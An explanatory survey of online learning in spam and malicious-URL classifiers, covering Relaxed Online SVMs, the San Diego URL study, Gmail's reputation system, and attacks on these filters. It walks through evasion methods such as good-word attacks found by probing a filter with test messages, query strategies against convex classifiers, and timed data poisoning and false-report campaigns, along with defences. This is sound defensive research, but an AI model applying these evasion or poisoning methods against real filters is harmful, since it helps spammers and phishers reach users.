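Since the best results came with a high C, Sculley and Wachman reasoned that the filter did not need the widest possible margin, which is the expensive part of the calculation. Their Relaxed Online SVM saves time in three ways:

- It retrains on only the most recent messages, 10,000 in the final version. Weights for features that do not occur in those messages stay as they were, so the filter still remembers rare but informative features from older mail.
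- It retrains less often. A full SVM retrains whenever y times the score is below 1. Lowering this limit to 0 would restrict retraining to actual errors, which made the filter slightly less accurate. The final version used 0.8, so it also retrained on messages that it had classified correctly but not by a wide enough margin.
- It stops the solver, the program that searches for the best weights, after one pass through the data. The full version rarely needed many more than ten.

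On trec05p-1 the relaxed filter took 24,720 CPU seconds, about a tenth of the original time. Its ranking error rose from 0.0084% to 0.0090%, or from 84 to 90 wrongly ordered pairs in a million. On the 2006 English collection it took 79% less time, and the error rose from 0.0232% to 0.0240%.

The researchers had tried out these settings on the same two collections, so the 2007 trial was a fairer test. *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* (Sculley and Wachman, 2007) reports that a version that retrained on only the last 500 messages had an error of 0.0099% on the public collection, compared with 0.0617% for SpamProbe. The 500-message window did more harm on a private collection, where the error was 0.0166%, compared with 0.0042% for a 5,000-message window.

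### Whole words or overlapping strings

A filter that uses whole words has one feature for each run of characters between spaces. If a spammer writes "prescripti0n" with a zero, the misspelling counts as a new word, and the filter has no weight for it. Sculley and Wachman's best filters used all overlapping strings of four characters, called 4-grams. "Prescription" contains nine of them, from "pres" to "tion", and the misspelling changes only the last two, so the other seven still add their weights to the score.

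Short words get less protection. "Viagra" contains only three 4-grams, and "vi@gra" changes all of them, although 4-grams that include a neighbouring space may survive. The filter can learn the new 4-grams once it has a labelled example.

4-grams also work in any language and on attachments, but the filter found more than 3.3 million different ones in trec05p-1, even though it read only the first 3,000 characters of each message. The full online SVM took almost four times as long with 4-grams as with words.

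### Which messages to label

Nobody labels all their mail, so the 2007 trial also included a test in which the filter could request labels for up to 1,000 messages of its choice. The public collection consisted of all 75,419 messages delivered to one server between April and July 2007. Sculley and Wachman's filter requested a label when a message's score was close to 0, the boundary between spam and ham. The table shows the results for one version of their filter:

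| Labels the filter received | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| All 75,419 messages | 0.010% |
| 1,000 messages near the boundary | 0.014% |
| The first 10,000 messages | 0.023% |
| 30,388 messages, all from certain users | 0.086% |
| The first 1,000 messages | 0.11% |
| 1,000 messages at random | 2.95% |

A thousand well-chosen labels were more useful than the first ten thousand. The method requires deciding in advance how close to the boundary a score must be for the filter to request a label. Two other versions of the filter did not use up their 1,000 labels, and their errors were three times as high.

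The result was less encouraging when only certain users supplied labels. The filter's error was 0.019% on mail to those users and 1.75% on mail to everyone else. It therefore mattered whose labels were missing, although Cormack had argued in 2006 that leaving out some labels would just have the same effect as using a smaller training set.

Wrong labels also increased the filters' error. The collection listed a German stock tip in capital letters as ham, although it was apparently spam. The error of all three versions jumped after that message and then gradually fell back. With full feedback, the best filters by then misclassified about one message in a thousand, while people may disagree about as many as 3% of messages, according to *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008). This would have made further improvements hard to measure.

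### Adding words typical of ham

The TREC collections are recordings, so no spammer could respond to the filters under test. A spammer who can respond can easily lower a linear score by adding words that are common in ham and rare in spam. Researchers call this the good-word attack.

Naive Bayes is also a linear classifier when its score is expressed in logarithms. Each word adds the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in ham. Suppose a filter blocks any message more likely to be spam than ham, and it puts the odds that a message is spam at 50 to 1, which is a log odds of 3.91. A word four times as common in ham as in spam adds −1.39. If the spammer adds three such words, the total falls to −0.25 and the message passes with its advertisement unchanged.

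The right words are hard to find. John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam filter project, reported two attempts at a conference in 2004 and later described them in Virus Bulletin. Adding random words got only 0.04% of the spam through. In the other attack, each message also contained a remote image that let the sender detect when someone opened it. The sender trained a second filter on the words that had got through, and 10,000 messages to one user yielded a small set of words that worked. Blocking remote images defeats this attack.

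Also in 2004, Wittel and Wu got spam past SpamBayes by adding 50 common English words, but the same attack failed against another filter, CRM114. Critics objected that the test messages had minimal headers, although most such filters rely heavily on headers.

### Finding good words by testing the filter

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured the attack on a much larger scale in 2005. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter is also linear, but training sets its weights to separate the two classes rather than to describe each one. They then worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

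Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam because spammers were already using them. Common English words helped, but it took about 850 or more of them. A better method, which needed no access to the filter, selected words that were frequent in news articles or online discussions but rare in a public archive of spam.

An attacker who can send test messages to the filter can find good words more effectively. The attacker turns a legitimate message into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it, which gives a message that is only just blocked. The attacker then adds one dictionary word to that message and sends it again. If it passes, the word is good. To find the strongest good words, the attacker adds a good word and a spam word to the message together and checks which outweighs the other.

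| How the attacker finds words | Words needed, naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed, maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists only | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam when both wrongly blocked 10% of ham. It was also easier to fool with test messages, because it gave some words very large weights. Its strongest good word supplied 63% of the score reduction needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. A stronger penalty on large weights forced the attacker to use 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

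### Evasion at nearly the lowest cost

A spammer may want to disguise a particular message with as few changes as possible. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes such an attack. The attacker starts from a legitimate message and lists every word in which it differs from the intended spam. The attacker then tries to remove one of these differences, or to replace two of them with one, and keeps the result if the filter still lets it through. When no such step works, the message differs from the intended spam in at most twice as many words as the best possible disguise. This guarantee holds for any linear filter whose features are either present or absent, if every change counts equally.

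On the Hotmail filters, the disguised messages had a median of 23 changes for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy, but the attacker needed a median of 261,000 and 119,000 test messages, respectively. Limiting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut the number of test messages to 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more changes. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, the attack could not begin because changing words in the body of the message never changed how the filter classified it.

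Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory from linear filters to every classifier for which either the blocked items or the permitted items form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These classifiers include linear ones and anomaly detectors that treat everything inside a sphere as normal.

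Let xᴬ be the item the attacker would most like to send. Changing it to x costs

A(x) = Σ c_d |x_d − xᴬ_d|

where c_d is the cost of changing feature d by one unit. All items that cost at most C form a diamond around xᴬ. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, and each corner changes just one feature. If the blocked set is convex and the classifier blocks every corner, it must also block everything inside the diamond, so evasion costs more than C. If one corner passes, the attacker has found an evasion that costs C. The attacker then tries a larger or smaller diamond and keeps narrowing the range.

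Suppose a detector uses 1,000 numerical measurements, and the attacker initially knows the lowest cost only to within a factor of 1,000. The attacker can find an evasion within 10% of the lowest cost in seven rounds, using at most 14,000 queries. This doesn't require mapping the whole boundary, which can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. If the permitted set is convex instead of the blocked set, checking the corners is not enough, but Nelson and colleagues give a randomised method that is still efficient. When the blocked set is convex, measuring cost by straight-line distance can make the problem exponentially hard.

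### What a real sender can do

The theory assumes that the attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of them and faces a classifier that does not change. But a spammer has to send an actual email. As Cormack points out in the 2008 survey, spam must also carry a payload for someone to act on, such as a product name, a link or a phone number. This limits how far a spammer can remove or replace words, but is much less of an obstacle to adding them. Lowd and Meek note that an attacker could disguise a list of good words by copying paragraphs from the internet that contain many of them.

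The number of test messages is a more serious limit, though how serious depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter. For a filter that protects 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many. A mail system can also withhold feedback by blocking remote images and not sending delivery errors. That works for a private filter, but anyone can open an account with a public mail service and see where the test messages end up. Random mistakes in the filter's decisions would not help much either, because the attacker could repeat each test and average the results.

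The TREC results suggest that spammers were not making full use of these methods at the time. Cormack found that the 2006 collections were no harder than those of 2005 and that the best and median filters had improved.

### Anticipating the attack or retraining after it

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game. The spammer finds the cheapest change that gets a message past a naive Bayes filter, and makes it if it costs less than the delivery is worth. The filter then takes this into account. When it receives a message x′, it considers every original spam message x that the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

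P_A(x′|spam) = Σ P(x|spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

A(x) is the message the spammer sends in place of x, and it may be x itself. The filter uses this sum instead of the usual probability of x′ in spam.

In a test with 481 spam messages, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 when the messages were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. With the same additions allowed, the filter designed to anticipate them missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, that filter missed 164 messages, compared with 408 for ordinary naive Bayes.

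These figures are based on the assumptions that the spammer knows the original filter completely, always makes the best move against it and does not know that the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic, and found only frequent retraining effective as a defence.

To test the good-word attack, researchers added good words to each spam message, one at a time, until the message passed the filter or contained 100 added words. With the strongest word lists, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. The researchers then retrained each filter on 5,000 more messages, in which the spam contained good words, and gave these messages extra weight. This brought the amount of spam each filter blocked to within 1.4% of its level before the attack.

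The result is encouraging, but the test somewhat favoured the defender. Lowd and Meek chose the extra weight that worked best on their test data, every altered message in the new training data had been labelled, and the attacker did not compile a new word list against the retrained filter. Retraining also teaches the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, an effect that the dictionary attack on SpamBayes exploits.

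A spammer who keeps adapting may not need many new words. Dalvi and colleagues ran their game for several rounds, and it never reached a stable state. After the spammer used certain good words, the filter learned to stop treating them as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer switched to others. The old words then disappeared from spam, the filter learned to treat them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer returned to them.

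## The UC San Diego classifier for malicious web addresses

A spammer can hide an advertisement among innocent words, but many scams still need the victim to click a link. Ma, Saul and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built a system that classifies web addresses, or URLs, without using the message that contains them. In *Identifying Suspicious URLs* (2009), they tested it on about 20,000 addresses a day for 100 days, comparing updates after every address with retraining once a day on the same data. This comparison makes their study the clearest test of strict online learning on a live security feed.

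The usual protection at the time was a blacklist of known malicious sites, but people may click on a link before its address is on the list. Only 55% of the malicious addresses in the study were on a blacklist. The researchers wanted to recognise the rest by what they had in common with earlier malicious addresses.

A large webmail provider supplied 6,000 to 7,500 malicious addresses a day from messages that users had marked as spam. Software removed the obvious mistakes, and people then checked the addresses by hand. The researchers drew harmless addresses at random from Yahoo's web directory, about two for every malicious one. They collected nearly 2 million addresses in all, despite outages between days 35 and 40.

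The program looked up each address as soon as it arrived, because details such as its host can change. Ma (2010) explains in the doctoral thesis *Learning to Detect Malicious URLs* that the group could run the classifiers later on the stored data, in the original order. Each classifier therefore received the same addresses, and received the correct label immediately after each prediction. The test doesn't show how many people would have clicked on a link before anyone reported and checked it.

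### What the classifier measures

Most of the features come from the text of the address. The program splits it at dots, slashes and similar marks, and treats each piece, or token, as a feature. It also records where each token occurs, because "com" is normal at the end of a site's name, but in the middle it may mean the site is imitating a well-known shop.

Other features describe the site's host computer and the people behind the site. They include the owner and registration date from WHOIS, the public register of domain names, as well as the host's network, country and connection speed. A site on a home connection may be running on a hijacked computer. The program also checks several blacklists, so the classifier supplements them.

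Every new token, owner or network becomes a new feature. The classifier had about 150,000 features on day 1, up to 500,000 on day 8 and 2.9 million on day 100. Of the 2.9 million, 62% came from the text of the addresses. One new feature was the owner name "DualManagementMedia", which belonged to a marketing company that had registered 27 spam sites.

Ma and colleagues left out the content of the web page because downloading a page takes longer than checking its address and may expose the user to an attack. Another reason was that some malicious sites show a harmless page to computers they suspect of belonging to security researchers. The group also ignored the message containing the link, so that the same classifier could check links in email, chat or a calendar.

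Looking up the host also takes time. According to Ma's thesis, a WHOIS query usually took one to three seconds. In *PhishDef* (2010), Le, Markopoulou and Faloutsos tested whether such queries were worth the delay. On one collection of phishing and harmless addresses, the type of classifier that did best in the San Diego study had an error rate of 2.60% with all features and 3.75% with the text of the address alone. Le and colleagues considered the difference small enough to justify a classifier that runs in the browser without any queries.

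### Four update rules

All the online classifiers in the San Diego study are linear. Each computes a score w·x, where x holds an address's features and w holds their weights, and predicts that the address is malicious if the score is positive. The label y is +1 for a malicious address and −1 for a harmless one. The classifiers differ in how they change the weights after receiving the label.

The perceptron, which dates from 1958, changes its weights only after a mistake:

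w ← w + y·x

For features that are either present or absent, this update adds 1 to the weight of every feature present in a malicious address that the classifier missed, or subtracts 1 if the address was harmless but wrongly flagged. The change is the same size however wrong the score was.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, σ(w·x) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). Stochastic gradient descent then adjusts the weights after each example:

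w ← w + γ(t − σ(w·x))·x

Here t is 1 for a malicious address and 0 for a harmless one, so a confident mistake causes a larger change than a near miss. The learning rate γ sets the step size. Many programs reduce it over time, but Ma and colleagues kept it at 0.01 so that the classifier could keep adapting.

The passive-aggressive (PA) rule makes the smallest change to the weights that brings the score to at least 1 for a malicious address, or at most −1 for a harmless one:

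w ← w + α·y·x, with α = max(0, (1 − y(w·x)) / ‖x‖²)

If every feature is either present or absent, ‖x‖² is the number of features present. The rule changes the weights only when the score is on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the correct side but too close to it. Like the Relaxed Online SVM for spam, it can therefore change the weights after a correct answer, but it uses only the current example.

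The confidence-weighted (CW) rule stores two numbers for each feature, an average weight μ and a variance that expresses how uncertain the weight is. After each example, it looks for the smallest change to these numbers that would make the classifier right about that example with a chosen probability, here 90%. The average weights change as follows:

μ ← μ + α·y·Σx

Σ contains the variances, and the size of α depends on the example. A feature that has rarely appeared has a high variance, so its weight changes a lot. As the feature appears in more examples, its variance falls and its weight changes less.

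Suppose an address has four tokens whose weights add up to −0.6, and the label says that it is malicious. Under the PA rule, α is (1 + 0.6)/4, or 0.4. Each token gains 0.4, and the score rises by 1.6 to exactly +1. The other rules treat the same address quite differently:

| Rule | Change in the tokens' weights | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | +1 each | 3.4 |
| Logistic regression, rate 0.01 | +0.0065 each | −0.57 |
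| Passive-aggressive | +0.4 each | 1.0 |
| Confidence-weighted, three familiar tokens and one new | Nearly all on the new token | Above 0 |

In the last row, if the familiar tokens have a variance of 0.01 and the new one a variance of 1, the new token receives 97% of the total change because the classifier has the least information about it.

### Results over 100 days

Ma and colleagues compared the online rules with a linear SVM, which trained on a whole batch of addresses at a time. The error is the share of all addresses misclassified by the end of the 100 days:

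| Classifier | Training | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | Once, on one day's addresses | 3.5% |
| SVM | Daily, on the previous day | Just under 3% |
| SVM | Daily, on the last 14 to 17 days | 1.8% |
| Perceptron | After every address | 2–3% |
| Logistic regression | After every address | About 1.6% |
| Passive-aggressive | After every address | About 1.6% |
| Confidence-weighted | After every address | About 1% |

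The SVM could use at most 17 days of data because the computer had only 4 gigabytes of memory. A larger computer would have narrowed the gap between batch and online learning, though it is not clear by how much. The online rules avoid this limit because they can discard each address after using it.

The researchers then trained two of the online rules, the perceptron and CW, only once a day. The perceptron's error rate rose by about one percentage point, and CW's rose by about as much, mainly because CW missed more malicious addresses. These classifiers therefore became noticeably out of date within a day.

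The researchers also tested the classifiers using only the 150,000 features from day 1, and CW then did no better than a perceptron. Adding new features helped only when the classifier learned quickly from them. The perceptron gained little from them, probably because it adjusted their weights too slowly.

At these error rates, a larger share of CW's alarms would be false in ordinary browsing, where malicious addresses are much rarer. CW missed 1% to 2% of malicious addresses each day. If it missed 1.5%, an overall error of 1% means that it wrongly flagged about 0.75% of harmless ones. If one address in 1,000 were malicious, only about 12% of its alarms would be real. The harmless addresses also came from a directory of established sites, which are probably easier to recognise than the links people receive from friends or shops.

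### Avoiding suspicious features

A criminal can evade the classifier by choosing an address that looks less suspicious. Ma's thesis mentions link-shortening services, which replace the telltale text with a random code, and free hosting services, which many legitimate sites also use. In an earlier experiment by the group, a batch classifier missed malicious pages that used either kind of service, as well as pages on legitimate sites that criminals had broken into.

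Criminals could buy some of the features that the classifier counted in a site's favour, such as the ending ".org", which cost only $10 a year. An old registration date is harder to obtain, and criminals can't simply remove themselves from a blacklist. Ma left open whether such features would be enough in the long run.

A classifier can wrongly flag a legitimate site because its network also hosts many malicious ones. Such sites were the most common false positives in the earlier experiment.

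### The effect of one false label

In the PA example, the label was correct. If the address had been harmless, its score of −0.6 would have been right, but a false "malicious" label would have caused the same update. The classifier would then give the address a score of +1 and block it. If another harmless address had a score of −0.6 and shared two of the same tokens, its score would rise to +0.2, so the classifier would block that one too.

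A correct label for the first address would undo the damage, since the PA rule would then subtract 0.5 from each token and bring the score to −1. But if the tokens are rare, that label may not arrive for a long time. Logistic regression with a rate of 0.01 would need more than 25 such false labels before it blocked the four-token address. The scores of real addresses move faster than this because they have more features, whose weights all change together.

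CW is most vulnerable to wrong labels when features are new. After one site from an unknown company is labeled as spam, CW can become more likely to classify the company's next site as spam. This is useful if the company is a spammer, but if the label was wrong, it penalizes an honest company. CW cannot distinguish the two cases until it receives more labels.

Le and colleagues give the example of someone falsely reporting the White House's website. CW might respond by treating the ending ".gov" as a strong sign of a malicious site. They preferred AROW (adaptive regularisation of weights), a variant of CW that balances correcting the latest mistake against keeping what it has already learned. According to *Exact Soft Confidence-Weighted Learning* (2012), its step size is

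α = max(0, 1 − y(μ·x)) / (xᵀΣx + γ)

In this formula, γ is a setting that makes each update smaller. If all four tokens in the example have a variance of 1 and γ is 12, each token's weight rises by only 0.1. The score rises from −0.6 to −0.2, and the address stays unblocked.

To test this, Le and colleagues randomly reversed some labels in a collection of about 8,000 addresses. AROW was about 95% accurate with 5% of labels reversed and 86% accurate with 45% reversed. CW did worse throughout, and the gap grew with the number of false labels. With correct labels, however, CW made slightly fewer errors than AROW on three of the four main collections. Random mistakes are easier to withstand than an attack because they partly cancel out, while an attacker can aim every false label at the same few tokens.

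The manual checks in the San Diego feed would have stopped many false reports. Ma suggested that a future version might learn from reports by browser toolbar users, but wondered whether it should delay those reports or first find out which users were reliable.

### Choosing when to poison the stream

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studied an attacker who knows the learning rule and the entire stream of examples, including those still to come, and can replace a limited number of them. The feature values must stay between −1 and 1. The attack targets logistic regression trained with online gradient descent, which is close to the second rule in the San Diego study.

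The order of the examples matters in online learning, so the attacker must choose which ones to change and how. Wang and Chaudhuri calculated how a small change to each example would affect all later weights, and used this to search for the most harmful changes. One attack changed the most influential example at each step, and another changed a consecutive run of examples. A third changed some examples at the start to teach the classifier the wrong rule, then others at regular intervals to reinforce it.

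They tested these attacks on streams of 400 examples from four data sets, one of them a collection of spam, and averaged the results over eight runs. Every classifier was more than 90% accurate before the attack. The attacks were highly effective on all the data sets except a simple artificial one. The best of them did more damage than reversing labels or using an attack designed for batch learning.

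The best time to attack depended on the learning rate and the attacker's aim. With a constant rate, an attacker who wanted to spoil the final classifier did best by changing examples near the end of the stream. One who wanted errors throughout the stream generally did better by starting early. If the rate fell quickly, the first examples had a lasting influence, and the classifier was especially vulnerable. The constant rate in the San Diego study avoids that weakness, but it gives an attacker a new chance to influence the classifier every day.

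Wang and Chaudhuri suggested averaging the weights from many recent steps so that a few examples could not dominate, but they did not test this defence. They also did not test PA or CW. A real attacker would not know the future stream, but this may not hinder them much. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) designed attacks that do not need this knowledge and found them nearly as good as the best possible ones.

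### Filtering examples before the update

A defender can also sanitise the data as they arrive, with a filter that checks each example. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compared several such filters for logistic regression. The simplest rejects any example whose feature vector is longer than a limit R. They proved that this hardly helps, because an attacker can bring the weights within a distance ε of any target after about

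C·log(λ/ε)

poisoned examples, where λ is the length of the target weight vector. The constant C grows as R shrinks, but a very small R also shuts out legitimate examples. Getting ten times closer to the target takes only a fixed number of extra examples.

A better filter, called Slab, uses the average malicious example μ₊ and the average harmless example μ₋ from a clean starting set. It accepts an example x with label y only if

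|(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ

The filter measures how far an example lies from the average of its labeled class, along the line that connects the two class averages, and rejects the example if this distance exceeds a threshold τ. An example that looks harmless but carries a "malicious" label will usually be too far from the malicious average. The choice of τ determines how many examples the filter rejects.

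The researchers tested the filters on streams of 400 or 1,000 examples, in which either 10% or 20% came from an attacker. Slab gave the best protection on all four data sets, and the length limit gave the worst. The filters usually worked best when they let through 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters slowed learning too much.

The damage also depended on how hard the task was. On medical records with only nine features, correct examples soon repaired the weights, but on film reviews with 100 features, an attacker facing a weak filter could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples.

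Wang and colleagues explain the difference with an extreme case. Each clean example contains one of 10,000 features, so it can correct only one weight. A poisoned example can lower 1,000 weights slightly without exceeding the length limit. Each poisoned example reduces the sum of the weights by at least 15.8, while ten clean examples raise the sum by at most 5.2. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, the attacker can almost certainly make the classifier wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples. If there is only one feature, the same proportion of poisoned examples causes errors on at most 10% of the clean ones.

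The San Diego classifier has millions of features, many of them rare, so it resembles the difficult case more than the easy one. Slab would not protect its new features either, because a token that was not in the starting set has an average of 0 in both classes and so does not affect the filter's calculation. The defender could keep updating the averages, but an attacker could then try to poison those too. Manual checking limits the attacker differently, by preventing them from choosing the labels.

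### Web-address detection in 2025 and 2026

The San Diego data are still useful for research. UC San Diego offers an anonymised 120-day version with about 2.4 million addresses and 3.2 million features. But recent work on phishing often uses language models or classifiers that developers retrain at intervals.

Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, found that most research on phishing detection does not account for how phishing changes over time. Their method calculates a drift score for each item by comparing its distance from known phishing with its distance from harmless examples, then combining the result with the classifier's confidence. A very unusual score suggests a wrong classification, and many moderately unusual scores suggest that the classifier needs retraining. The classifier does not change after each item.

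A language model can judge an address without special training. *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) describes a test of models that run in the user's browser. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters recognised 94 of 100 malicious pages but wrongly flagged 10 of 100 harmless ones. It missed fewer malicious pages than an older machine-learning classifier, but a browser with that many false alarms would be unusable.

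Developers can also put a few labelled addresses in the model's instructions, an approach that *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026) evaluates. *Eliciting Least-to-Most Reasoning for Phishing URL Detection* (2026) concerns instructions that lead the model through the problem in steps. With both methods, developers can change the instructions at any time without changing the model's weights.

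*MalURLBench* (2026) shows that malicious addresses can also fool the language models behind AI agents that open web pages for their users. It proposes a small separate model that checks each address first. The researchers trained this model in a batch, on a small set of examples with written explanations.

Google (2024) announced that Chrome's standard protection would check sites in real time against a list of those already confirmed as unsafe, while an enhanced mode would also use machine-learning models. Chrome also has a phishing classifier on the user's device. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, which examined versions from 2019 to 2023, found that Google had begun to update this model separately from the browser. Google can therefore replace the model without waiting for a new version of Chrome, but that is different from changing the model's weights after every address.

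It is hard to tell from outside whether any large service still updates its classifier after each example. Ma wrote in 2010 that industrial organisations had adopted the San Diego group's techniques, but did not name them or say whether they updated this way. A browser like Chrome now has less need to do so, because a real-time list can block a newly confirmed address at once. But the list cannot block the same criminal's next address until that one is confirmed too, so the speed of retraining a classifier still matters.

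## Gmail and Exchange Online: filters that learn from many users

The San Diego classifier learned from messages that people had marked as spam in a webmail service. Large mail services use such reports to train their own filters. Gmail is Google's mail service, and Exchange Online is Microsoft's service for businesses and other organisations. Each has so many users that a new spam campaign reaches thousands of mailboxes at about the same time, and the first people to report it can protect the rest. But spammers can also open accounts and file their own reports.

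Google's engineers have described a filter that learns at two speeds. Its record of each sender changes as mail and reports come in, which is close to online learning in the strict sense. The classifiers that examine message content learn online in the broad sense, because Google replaces them with new versions trained on recent data.

### Sender reputation

*The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) describes Gmail's filter as it was in about 2007. The filter combined hand-written rules, learned rules, a program that grouped similar messages, and a reputation score for each sender.

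A reputation score is useful only if the filter can identify the sender, but anyone can put a false address in the "From" line. Google was therefore an early adopter of two ways to check senders. With Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature.

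Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, explained how Google scored the domains it could authenticate. Metro (2007), summarizing that paper in *Gmail's spam filtering*, reported that Google could authenticate 74% of legitimate mail and about 40% of spam. The score ran from 0% for a domain that sent only spam to 100% for one that sent none. It depended on how the filter had classified the domain's earlier messages and on how often users had marked them as spam or as legitimate. With thresholds of 5% and 80%, for example, the filter blocked mail from domains that scored below 5%, accepted mail from those above 80%, and left the rest to a statistical filter. Most domains scored below 5% or above 80%, so the filter could judge their mail by reputation alone.

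Taylor and colleagues call this "a simple form of online semi-supervised learning". A semi-supervised program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The filter uses its own verdicts in place of the missing labels, so a mistake about a sender can affect how it treats that sender's next message.

It is hard to decide how much a user's report should count. Suppose a domain's score is the share of its messages that count as legitimate, and that accepted messages count as legitimate unless someone reports them. A company has a score of 95% based on 100,000 messages. Criminals then break into its mail server and send spam, which the filter accepts because of the high score. If one recipient in ten reports the spam, 90% of the new messages still count as legitimate, so the score never falls below 90%. If each reported message counts ten times, the score falls below 80% after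 about 24,000 spam messages.

However, the same weighting helps a spammer who controls some accounts. Suppose the filter has sent all 1,000 messages from a new domain to the spam folder. Six "not spam" reports would raise the domain's score above 5%, and 286 would raise it above 80%.

Spammers can also exploit the reputation of established mail services. Taylor and colleagues found them opening thousands of accounts with these services, whose messages pass the authentication checks and come from a respected domain. The services required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, but the spammers got people to solve the puzzles. A service has more trouble scoring its outgoing mail than its incoming mail, because it often doesn't find out how the recipient or the recipient's filter classified a message.

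### Rules learned from millions of features

Google used its own learning algorithm to work out rules for classifying messages. The algorithm combined elements of decision trees, which classify an item through a series of questions, with logistic regression. Engineers still had to think of useful features, but the algorithm determined how to combine them and how much weight to give each.

It also estimated the probability that a message was spam, which lets a service treat different kinds of spam differently. If p is that probability, blocking the message makes sense when

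p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where c_FP is the cost of blocking a legitimate message and c_FN the cost of letting the unwanted one through. If blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as showing someone an advertisement, the filter should block suspected advertisements only above 91%. If a successful phishing message does as much harm as a lost legitimate one, the threshold for phishing is 50%. Taylor and colleagues considered treating phishing more aggressively for this reason.

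The amount of data ruled out many standard methods. Taylor and colleagues give the example of ID3, a simple algorithm for building decision trees, which needs on the order of n·f² steps for n messages and f features. Even a modest mail service may have millions of training messages and almost as many features, since every short string of characters in every language can be a feature. With a million of each, ID3 would need about 10¹⁸ steps, which would take about 32 years at a billion steps per second. A single computer might not have enough memory for the list of features. Google therefore spread the training over many processors.

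The filter also had to learn quickly from a few examples, because the senders and text in a phishing campaign against one bank's customers could change every hour.

Taylor and colleagues also wanted to be able to explain why the filter had marked a message as spam, partly to find faults in the algorithm. They said the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, does not allow this. By 2018, however, Gmail was using neural networks. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, lists the parts of its filter as a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier (a neural network with many layers) and a few techniques that Google kept secret.

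Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, recommends such combinations because an attacker has to get past all the parts at once. In a variation on the good-word attack, one spammer used text that the filter would process but the recipient would not see. When an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy, so the spammer filled the first with the names of reputable websites.

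### Users report only some mistakes

Both the reputation system and the learned rules depended heavily on users' reports, but many people rarely or never report anything. In 2007, some users also read their Gmail in other mail programs, which had no button for reporting spam to Google.

When users don't report spam, the training program can mislabel it as legitimate. Suppose a new scam reaches 10,000 inboxes and 1,000 people report it. If the program treats every unreported message in an inbox as legitimate, it will learn from 1,000 copies labelled spam and 9,000 labelled legitimate. The next version of the filter will then rate the scam as more likely to be legitimate. According to Taylor and colleagues, this can happen whenever fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam.

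Taylor and colleagues considered the problem worse for legitimate messages in the spam folder, where many users rarely look. Google used several rules of thumb to choose training messages that were less likely to have wrong labels, but Taylor and colleagues do not describe the rules.

Google decided not to sort the spam folder by score, although this would have made legitimate messages easier to find. Spammers regularly sent test messages to their own accounts, and the sorting would have shown them how close each message had come to passing the filter. For the same reason, Google left the scores out of message headers, although they would have helped people who used other mail programs.

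Even complete reports would not settle every case, because people disagree about what they want. Google defined spam as anything the user did not want, so a newsletter could be spam for one subscriber and not for another. Taylor and colleagues concluded that bulk mail required separate decisions for each user. Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's security service for Exchange Online, can now move advertising to a "Promotions" folder and learns from users who move messages in or out, according to a notice from Microsoft (2026). Users can therefore correct the filter without marking a shop's newsletter as spam.

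### Spammers who report their own mail as legitimate

Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to get their mail delivered by reporting huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam". At least four large attempts took place between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is poisoning aimed at integrity, and unlike the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, it depends on false labels. Bursztein does not say how much effect the four attempts had.

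One defence is to keep a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying much of the training data. Bursztein suggests limiting the number of examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional report from the same user less weight. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 accounts and each submits 500 false reports, for a total of 500,000. With a limit of ten reports per account, only 10,000 count. If an account's first report counts fully, its second as a half, its third as a third and so on, the 500,000 reports count as about 6,800. Honest users lose some influence too, since three reports from one user count as about 1.8.

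Per-account limits raise the number of accounts an attacker needs. Bursztein considers the widespread use of these limits a major reason for the active black market in accounts. The limits therefore work best when accounts are hard to create or steal.

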